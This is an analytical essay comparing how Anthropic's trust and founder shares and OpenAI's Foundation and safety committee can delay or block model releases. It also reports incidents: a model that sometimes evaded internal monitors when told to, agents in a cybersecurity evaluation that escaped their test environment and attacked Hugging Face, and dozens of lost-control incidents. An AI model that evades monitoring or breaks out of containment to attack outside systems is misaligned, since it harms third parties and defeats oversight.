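A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" to remove them, according to a Reuters article on Ya Libnan (*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, 2026). The Class F share ends if there are fewer than three members for 90 days. Reuters adds that a founder's successor counts towards the minimum, so the share could last for a very long time.

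According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, when Class F ends the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. If only a third of the seats come up each year, taking over the board requires more than one election.

Founder control prevents shareholders from making Anthropic hurry, and it is equally effective against diversified shareholders who might prefer a slower release. Anthropic says in the prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but shareholders can't replace them if they judge risk poorly.

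### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep a check on how Anthropic balances profit against its public purpose. It has five seats for trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic created the trust's special class of stock when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. At first the trust could elect only a few directors, and that number grew in stages to a majority.

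The trust now elects four of the seven directors. The holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, so in practice the founders choose them. Dario Amodei holds one of those three seats, and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, holds another. Anthropic had not named the third director when Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September.

Before the offering, Yasmin Razavi held the third seat. Investors with voting preferred shares had elected her, as the pseudonymous writer loops explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). When Anthropic went public, outside investors therefore lost the only director they could choose, although people usually expect a listing to give shareholders more influence.

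*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats carries extra approval requirements. If someone outside the trust has to give that approval, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats, which isn't a majority.

The other weak point is that the trust loses its majority when one of its seats is empty. Jay Kreps, one of the directors the trust had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees still had not replaced him in early October. That left Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, who could only tie with the other three directors. Under the charter then in force, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. So for about five months, he could have won a vote even if all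 the trust's directors opposed him.

Anthropic's main safeguard is an independent trust with the power to elect most of its board. That power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She can't choose the trust's directors, but her seat makes the committee less independent.

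#### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a group of trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Investors have no part in the choice, so they can't install a friendly trustee. But a small group that chooses its own members can come to think alike, and outsiders can't easily correct that.

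Four of the five seats were filled in late October 2026.

| Trustee | Main outside role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Global health; formerly at GiveWell, which evaluates charities |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | National security; once advised Senator John McCain |
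| Ben Bernanke | None listed by Lichtenberg | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist at Harvard; member of JASON, which advises the US government | Shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up |

Bernanke joined the trust in June, five months before the offering, and Stubbs joined in October. Together they make up half of its present members. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put increasing pressure on the structure.

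The trust's membership has changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was joining, but Lichtenberg's October list doesn't include him. Two earlier trustees with a background in AI safety, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, left by the spring of 2024. Christiano went to lead the US government's AI Safety Institute. Matheny left because of a potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. His departure suggests that the trust takes such conflicts seriously but loses people who know the subject best as a result, since most of them work for organizations with some connection to the labs.

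Owning no shares removes a trustee's most obvious conflict of interest, but others may remain. The founders' pledges cover about $111 billion of stock at the offering price, and the Public Benefit Fund has another $70 billion. Much of that money will have to go to charities and research groups, and some trustees run organizations of that kind. A trustee could therefore hope that Anthropic's founders will one day support their cause. This concern comes from the size of the planned donations, not from anything a trustee has done. A rule barring Anthropic, its fund and its founders from giving to a sitting trustee's organization would address most of it.

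### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that parts of it could be changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the project, describes three ways to amend it. One allows a large enough majority of stockholders to make changes without the trustees' consent.

A safeguard like this is a sensible precaution against trustees who turn out to be incompetent or hostile to the company's mission. Investors who dislike a delay could also use it, so the size of the required majority is very important. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found two alternatives in an early charter: 85% of the general vote, excluding the trust's own shares, or a set of separate majorities that included 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. AI Lab Watch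 was unsure whether these were the supermajorities Anthropic had described publicly, because the trust agreement was still secret and could have contained others.

Those percentages are now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic has since rewritten its charter. The September 2026 version barred anyone from converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic published with its prospectus in October.

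Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Overruling the trust is presumably one of the "limited matters" on which Class E has a vote. If he is right, the power to overrule the trust, once held mainly by investors, now belongs jointly to the executives whom the trust is supposed to check and the staff who work for them.

This makes it easier to resist financial pressure. Outside shareholders have less than half of the general vote, so they couldn't reach a supermajority without the founders. Even under the old 85% rule, the founders would need only about 70% of the Class A votes in addition to their own 50.1%.

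But the change also makes the trust's safety depend heavily on the employees. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its mission and would probably object to an attempt to weaken the trust for the sake of an early launch. They also own shares, so a long delay and a falling share price might make them easier to persuade.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its special share. If the share disappeared or passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's rules on the company's public purpose, KSL reports. Those rules leave directors wide discretion, so they would be a much weaker safeguard than a trust that can replace the directors.

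### How Anthropic approves a release

The trust and the founders' share determine who sits on the board, but most decisions about models are made below board level. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, checks whether the new model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use.

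Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also writes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains how it plans to deal with them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose job is to see that the company follows the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans to develop or release a model.

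The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee the safety and security of the models. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust had elected both directors, so the committee has some independence from the founders. However, neither comes from AI research, and the power to oversee a process is weaker than the power to approve or reject its result.

The trust has no general right to approve models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Under the September charter, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

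The one exception is that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to risks that other companies' AI already makes unavoidable.

Suppose a new Claude model could help an amateur attack a water company's computers, and Anthropic's safeguards would stop only some attempts. Management might argue that releasing the model would make little difference because a rival's model can already provide the same help. Competition encourages this reasoning, since every lab can point to another one. Now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, the strongest formal limit on this argument is probably the requirement that two separate bodies accept it.

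The limit depends on how management describes its reasoning. If management bases the report mainly on the strength of the safeguards and mentions rivals only in passing, it could say that the report doesn't rely "heavily" on rivals. An executive who wanted to avoid the trustees would have a reason to write the report that way, and the board would have to notice that this had happened.

### When sales wants to launch and the safety team wants to wait

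Sharma imagines a launch that customers expect and for which the company has already reserved computing capacity. To apply this to Anthropic, suppose the safety team finds a weakness in the new model's safeguards two weeks before the launch and asks for 90 more days. The head of sales wants to go ahead, and Dario Amodei agrees.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the first person who could stop the launch. The policy gives the decision to both the officer and the chief executive, so the officer could refuse to accept the risk assessment. Sharma asks how Anthropic would resolve such a disagreement. The officer's refusal would stop the launch if both must agree, but the officer could only object if the chief executive makes the final decision.

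If the officer gives way, the safety team's best hope would be the committee, because Narasimhan and Liddell could ask for a full board meeting before the launch. The board has authority over management and can order Amodei to wait. That takes four votes if all seven directors take part, and the trust's four directors could supply them without help from anyone the founders chose. If Amodei ignored the order, the same four could dismiss him as chief executive.

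The trustees would matter most if those four directors were divided. They couldn't order a delay, but they could replace a director who supported the launch with one who opposed it. Finding a new director usually takes weeks, so the model might come out first. A late intervention could still help because Anthropic runs its models through its own service and its partners' clouds, so it could take the model offline, as it did with Fable 5, though it couldn't undo any harm already done.

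| Who | What they could do | Would it stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Refuse to accept the risk assessment | Yes, if the policy requires both executives to agree |
| Safety and risk committee | Take the dispute to the full board | Only if the board then acts |
| Board | Order a delay, or dismiss the chief executive | Yes, with four votes out of seven |
| Trust, in an ordinary case | Advise, or replace its directors | Probably too late, though the new board could withdraw the model |
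| Trust, if the case relies heavily on other labs' risks | Refuse to approve the Risk Report | Yes |
| Other founders | Use Class F to replace Amodei as a director | No, because he could still be chief executive |
| Outside shareholders | Complain, sell their shares or sue | Almost certainly not in time |
| Employees | Refuse to work on the launch, or threaten to leave | Possibly, if enough of them did it |

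The table has no row for Amazon or Google because neither could vote on the launch, though both could still contact Amodei directly.

The board has enough power to stop the chief executive from overriding a delay. But the directors might not hear about the dispute in time, or might not trust a safety team over a founder who knows far more about AI than they do. They would also remember how quickly Altman returned to OpenAI after its board fired him in 2023. A director might reasonably prefer negotiating a 30-day delay to risking a similar fight over a 90-day one.

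### Who can enforce the trust agreement

If the trustees or the company broke the trust agreement, an outside investor or group of investors could sue only if they held at least 10% of the voting power of the agreement's "Non-Trust Voting Shares". They must have held that stake continuously for a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

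The threshold is very high for a company this size. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting stock equal to about 28% of Anthropic's roughly 13.3 billion shares. That leaves at most 9.6 billion Class A shares, and fewer after subtracting other suppliers' Class N shares. If there are 8 billion Class A shares, a group would need 800 million, worth about $66 billion at the offering price and equal to about 70% of all the shares that Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold in the offering. Investors who first bought shares in November 2026 can't qualify before November 2027, however many they hold.

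Amazon and Google presumably can't use the rule, because their Class N shares carry no general voting power. This protects Anthropic from lawsuits by its biggest business partners, but it leaves a few very large funds as the only outsiders with a realistic chance of qualifying.

The voting trustees, the company and the holder of Class F, all insiders, can each enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% test. If the trustees neglected their duties in a way that suited the founders, Anthropic and Founder LLC would have little reason to sue them. As Sharma notes, the restriction applies only to the trust agreement, so shareholders keep their other legal remedies, such as a claim over a misleading prospectus.

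Such a lawsuit wouldn't help much with the disputed launch, because releasing a model too early could be reckless without breaking any term of the trust agreement. The threshold matters more for slow failures, such as trustees who leave seats empty for years or keep re-electing directors who never question management.

### Is the trust a serious experiment?

Some criticism of the trust is now out of date. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque because its terms were secret. Loops had made the same complaint two weeks earlier and asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, which Anthropic did on October 26. The criticism was fair during the three years when Anthropic asked the public to rely on a trust whose rules almost nobody could read.

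The same article describes the trust as able to block important company decisions. That is true when the trustees must approve a Risk Report, but it overstates their power over ordinary releases.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the opposite worry, that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees at will. It was published when preferred investors' votes still counted towards a supermajority. The new structure resolves much of this worry about investors, but not about the founders, if Mowshowitz is right that they need only their employees' support. "Powerless" also seems too strong for a body that can replace most of the board.

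Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety research, which supports his view. That matters less for choosing directors, which depends more on independence and good judgment than on technical knowledge, than for deciding whether a model really adds little to the existing danger, a question management will know much more about. The trustees could hire their own experts, and the empty fifth seat would be an obvious place for one.

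Others take the structure seriously as a test of whether a company can sell shares to the public and keep its mission. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, discussed the filing with the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance. The result is still open because the share price could put pressure on the company, as Tallarita warned NPR. Under the rules, disappointed shareholders lack the votes to reverse a safety decision, but the share price can still fall, and founders and employees may care when it does.

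Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust seems to be an experiment, because it has never publicly overruled management on a release. Management may never have given it cause to, or the trustees may have prevented something in private. The clearest evidence that the trust can constrain management would be a case in which the directors it appointed imposed an expensive delay that CEO Dario Amodei opposed, and then kept their seats.

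### Three rules for a pause

Sharma thinks investors should find out whether a company would keep a safety commitment if it missed a revenue target, and proposes three rules that any AI company's board could adopt.

First, a board would state in advance who can stop a release, what evidence is enough, what has to change before work resumes and who can override the decision. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. Anthropic has done part of this by naming its two decision-makers and requiring extra approval in one kind of case. But it hasn't said whether a single refusal is enough to stop a release when, as in the example, the chief executive wants to launch and the officer doesn't. Anthropic could settle this by adding one sentence.

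Written reasons would also make an override more uncomfortable, since a court might read them after an accident. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise executives to write as little as possible, so the board would need to insist on a proper explanation.

The second rule is to plan funding for a possible delay. Before approving a launch, the board would ask the chief financial officer to calculate how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customers, cash, financial forecasts and staff pay. Anthropic could easily fund such a delay today, but the exercise would be more valuable in a few years, when its computing bills are much larger. Directors might also see a delay as an expected cost rather than a failure if the company had already budgeted for it.

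Sharma's question about pay matters more for some staff than for others. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, but a 1% fall in the share price would cost him about $200 million on paper. Changing bonuses would therefore make little difference to him, but it could make a large difference to a sales manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's revenue.

The third rule is to set clear consequences for anyone who overrides the safeguards without authorization. Management would also have to report any bypass promptly to the responsible board committee and follow a plan to correct it. Sharma also wants companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when a lab materially changes the protections it promised and, where possible, for a right to end the contract. Large customers could often get such terms, and unlike the outside shareholders, they wouldn't need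 $66 billion of stock to enforce them.

Anthropic's board would find it hardest to punish the company's most senior leaders. It could easily dismiss a junior executive, but dismissing Amodei would mean removing a founder whose allies control 50.1% of the general vote and whose staff might leave with him. A smaller penalty might be more credible because the directors would be more willing to use it. For example, they could transfer his right to approve releases to the safety and risk committee for a year.

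## How OpenAI's foundation and safety committee can stop a release

OpenAI's overseers have more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trustees, who choose most of Anthropic's directors but rarely rule on a model themselves. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt any release. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to keep this arrangement so that two state attorneys general would not oppose its restructuring.

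### From charity to shareholder company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware non-profit in 2015. A non-profit has no shareholders, so OpenAI's donors had no claim on future profits. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that this made it difficult for OpenAI to raise capital and pay its staff partly in shares.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the non-profit. Investors could receive profits up to a cap, which was 100 times their investment for the first backers. A first backer who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would receive whatever was left after every investor had reached their cap. The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become extremely rich, because its early investors would then have had nothing more to gain from further growth.

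OpenAI's first plan to replace this structure would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charitable assets in that state. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. That September, MLex reports, the two officials told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement.

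Bonta and Jennings let the restructuring go ahead in late October 2025. Investors got ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, with uncapped returns and a clearer route to selling those shares on the stock market. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a large stake and kept the right to choose the directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups, considers the restructuring a major loss for the public but thinks the remaining safety powers are worth defending.

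### What the attorneys general required

Most of the conditions are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). As long as the Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock, it appoints every director of the commercial company and can remove them. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those carry no vote.) The memorandum describes the power to appoint as "sole" but not the power to remove, so other shareholders may also be able to vote a director out, though they couldn't choose the replacement.

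The commercial company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, agree to a merger that changes who controls it, or create most kinds of new stock whose holders vote on directors.

The most unusual condition is that OpenAI's directors must decide safety and security issues based on the mission alone, disregarding every other interest, including stockholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance those interests with its mission.

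Directors aren't supposed to count the money the lab loses by waiting (D in the earlier inequality) on shareholders' behalf. In the invented example, a director following the rule would compare the expected $5 billion of harm to outsiders with whatever the public would lose by getting the model late, and ignore the lab's $1 billion loss from waiting.

Financial interests could still influence how directors interpret the mission. A director might sincerely believe that OpenAI can make AGI benefit humanity only if it stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that it can stay ahead only if it keeps growing. That director could vote for an early release without consciously weighing shareholders' interests. The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what that phrase covers. A known flaw in a model's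 safeguards surely counts. The time set aside for testing before a launch probably should too, but OpenAI might treat that as a scheduling decision.

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI must give the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This matters because OpenAI could set those thresholds too low. The contract isn't public, but OpenAI had to send a copy to California Attorney General Rob Bonta.

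California's attorney general is also entitled to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, and to at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. He can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives him time to go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto.

### How a model gets approved

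Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, staff test whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

The Safety Advisory Group, a team of leaders from across OpenAI, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. In practice, the decision falls to Sam Altman or someone he designates, according to Stokel-Walker, and the safety committee can then intervene. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* describes the committee as having final authority over releases, but Altman's approval stands unless the committee chooses to act.

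GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, went through this process in the summer of 2026. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the Critical level. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

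OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Somebody had to decide whether the better alignment made up for the weaker monitoring, and reasonable people could have disagreed.

OpenAI also had no finished standard to apply. The framework, last revised in April 2025, leaves the safeguards for Critical models to a future update, and Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical without making that update. An independent committee is most useful when, as here, there is no written rule to check the model against. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements about Astra mentions the committee, so its role is unclear.

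#### If the committee says no

Suppose the advisory group finds a new model acceptable and Altman approves it, but the committee wants 90 more days of testing. The committee can require the delay. If the commercial company released the model anyway, it would break its contract with the Foundation, and Bonta could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which the memorandum names for such disputes.

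The Foundation's board could also dismiss the commercial company's directors, but that would mean removing almost all of its own members from the company's board.

The Foundation's board could also get around the committee by replacing its members. The memorandum does not prevent this, as long as the chair has no seat on the commercial board. The committee's authority is better protected, because OpenAI promised that the committee would keep the power to halt releases, and the Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

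The committee also has to learn of a problem before it can act. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend every meeting of the commercial board and receives the same information as its directors. That access wouldn't help if a dispute between the safety staff and management never reached the board.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Her account concerns an internal review board, not the Foundation's committee, but any reviewer who relies on the chief executive for information could be misinformed in the same way.

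### Has the committee delayed anything?

The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory group that included Altman (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024 he left and the committee gained the authority to delay launches, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

When the restructuring closed a year later, there was still no public sign that the committee had used this authority. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman called the non-profit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence of the non-profit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

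In May 2026 Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter was under oath, and lawyers for an opponent of OpenAI could question him. But he had reason to present the committee as active, because he was describing its work, as a member, in a case about whether OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission. In the quoted testimony, he didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted. A three-month delay in the middle of a race with Google would be strong evidence that the committee can overrule commercial interests, but a three-day delay at a convenient moment would be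 weak evidence. Management's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything expensive.

OpenAI slowed its work several times in the months after the trial. It presented each decision as the company's own.

| What OpenAI held back | Source | Committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, not named | Kolter's testimony | Formally requested both delays |
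| Other models, not named | Kolter's testimony | Caused delays by asking for more information |
| Some training of its newest models, for two weeks in summer 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Its largest training run, until August 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Astra, for several weeks before September 3 | OpenAI | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 | CBS News | Unknown |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the training pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the work it monitors. OpenAI then chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes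 accept a delay for safety, but they provide much less evidence about whether the committee could force a delay if the chief executive disagreed.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

The committee's hardest test so far involved models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. By June 27, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious agent behaviour to this evaluation but saw no need to stop it, according to Not For Private Gain. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

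A power to halt releases doesn't help when a model does damage during testing, but the committee also oversees safety practices in model development. It could presumably have ordered OpenAI to stop the evaluation if it had known what was happening. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack.

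### How independent are the overseers?

When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the commercial board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but a director who has just approved a plan to sell a product may still find it hard to ask whether that product should exist.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much. But she considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have made charitable grants and had little control over the business. Her comparison seems right, because a grant-making charity with no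 say over directors couldn't have stopped a dangerous release.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has described the Foundation in terms close to the proposals that Aprill thought worse. He testified at the Musk trial that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the non-profit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its legal powers. But if he sees safety as the company's job, the Foundation may be slow to challenge the company's judgment.

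The Foundation also has money at stake, because it holds OpenAI shares worth nearly $200 billion. If delaying a model lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion on paper. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in its first full year of grant-making, so the loss would equal up to twenty years of grants at that rate. In a safety decision, the directors aren't allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, but they may still find it hard to ignore the medical research that the money could fund.

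David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. As customers, they would want reliable models but might also want new ones soon.

#### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI's agreements with both states required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but an outsider serves the purpose at least as well.

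Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and was an early trustee of Anthropic's trust. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in model evaluations or anything related to OpenAI.

He is unlikely to treat the committee's work as a formality. According to Jordan News, he warned that rapid AI development could soon create a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the committee's approvals if a director with those views stayed on it through several major releases, and his resignation in protest would be a clear warning.

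Christiano is only one member of the safety committee. The Decoder listed its members in September 2024 as Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four still serve, the committee has five members including Christiano, and three of them also sit on the commercial board. Christiano and Kolter would need at least one of those three to form a majority.

Committee members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI's safety teams produce far more test results than five part-time directors can read. Without staff of their own, the directors depend on summaries from the people whose work they are supposed to check. The Foundation could fix this itself, because OpenAI must provide it with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable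 if the two disagree.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

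According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, which supports OpenAI's point about other labs but doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people.

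Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged practices, but the published accounts of his complaint don't describe an investor pressing OpenAI to cut its testing short. They would better support a claim that OpenAI profited from carelessness than a claim that its shareholders demanded it.

#### Why not use the memorandum?

The lawsuit doesn't appear to rely on the memorandum. Its reported claims are based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

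Bonta may have chosen to argue deception because it is easier to prove than a breach of the mission-only rule. He can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. To prove a breach, he would have to show what directors considered when they made a decision, and they are unlikely to have written down that they put revenue first. The older laws also provide remedies that the memorandum lacks, including civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

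The size of those penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable funds, which Bonta's office is also supposed to protect, so he may care more about court orders that change how OpenAI tests its models than about the money.

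He can still bring a claim under the memorandum, because it reserves his other rights and stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it. He has already sued the Foundation as well as the company, which treats the Foundation as partly responsible for the conduct it oversaw.

Other attempts to hold OpenAI to its promises have achieved less. Musk asked a federal court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

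In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The law lets a lab choose its own safety plan but requires the lab to follow it and describe it honestly. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law but did not say whether it would investigate.

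OpenAI has since made such claims harder to bring. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain found that the new document omits the promise to stop development when a model reaches a Critical level. If OpenAI broke that promise, California might have no claim under SB 53, but the state could still argue that the promise had misled the public. Bonta is making a similar argument now.

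### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a release against the chief executive's wishes? | The Safety and Security Committee, for any model | The board; the trust only if the case for release relies heavily on other labs' risks |
| Who can dismiss directors? | The Foundation's board, for every seat | The trust for four of seven seats; the founders in practice for the rest |
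| Who can enforce the rules? | California's attorney general, in court | The trustees, the company, the founders' company, or investors with 10% of the eligible votes |
| Have the overseers publicly used their power over a release? | Yes, by requesting two delays | No |

OpenAI's overseers have more power over individual releases than Anthropic's trustees, and a public official who owns no shares can go to court to defend those powers. But Anthropic's trustees don't also sit on the board they are supposed to check. OpenAI could get most of that advantage by appointing more people like Christiano, until directors without a seat on the commercial company's board hold a majority on the committee. Anthropic would have to change its rules to give its trustees the power that Kolter's committee has.

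## Disclosure and personal conflicts across the labs

Anthropic designed its own trust, and OpenAI designed its own safety committee. Google, Meta and SpaceX have nothing similar. All five must follow ordinary rules on conflicts of interest, and those with listed shares must also follow securities law, which governs what companies tell investors. Several governments have added laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models.

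### Outside investments and recusal

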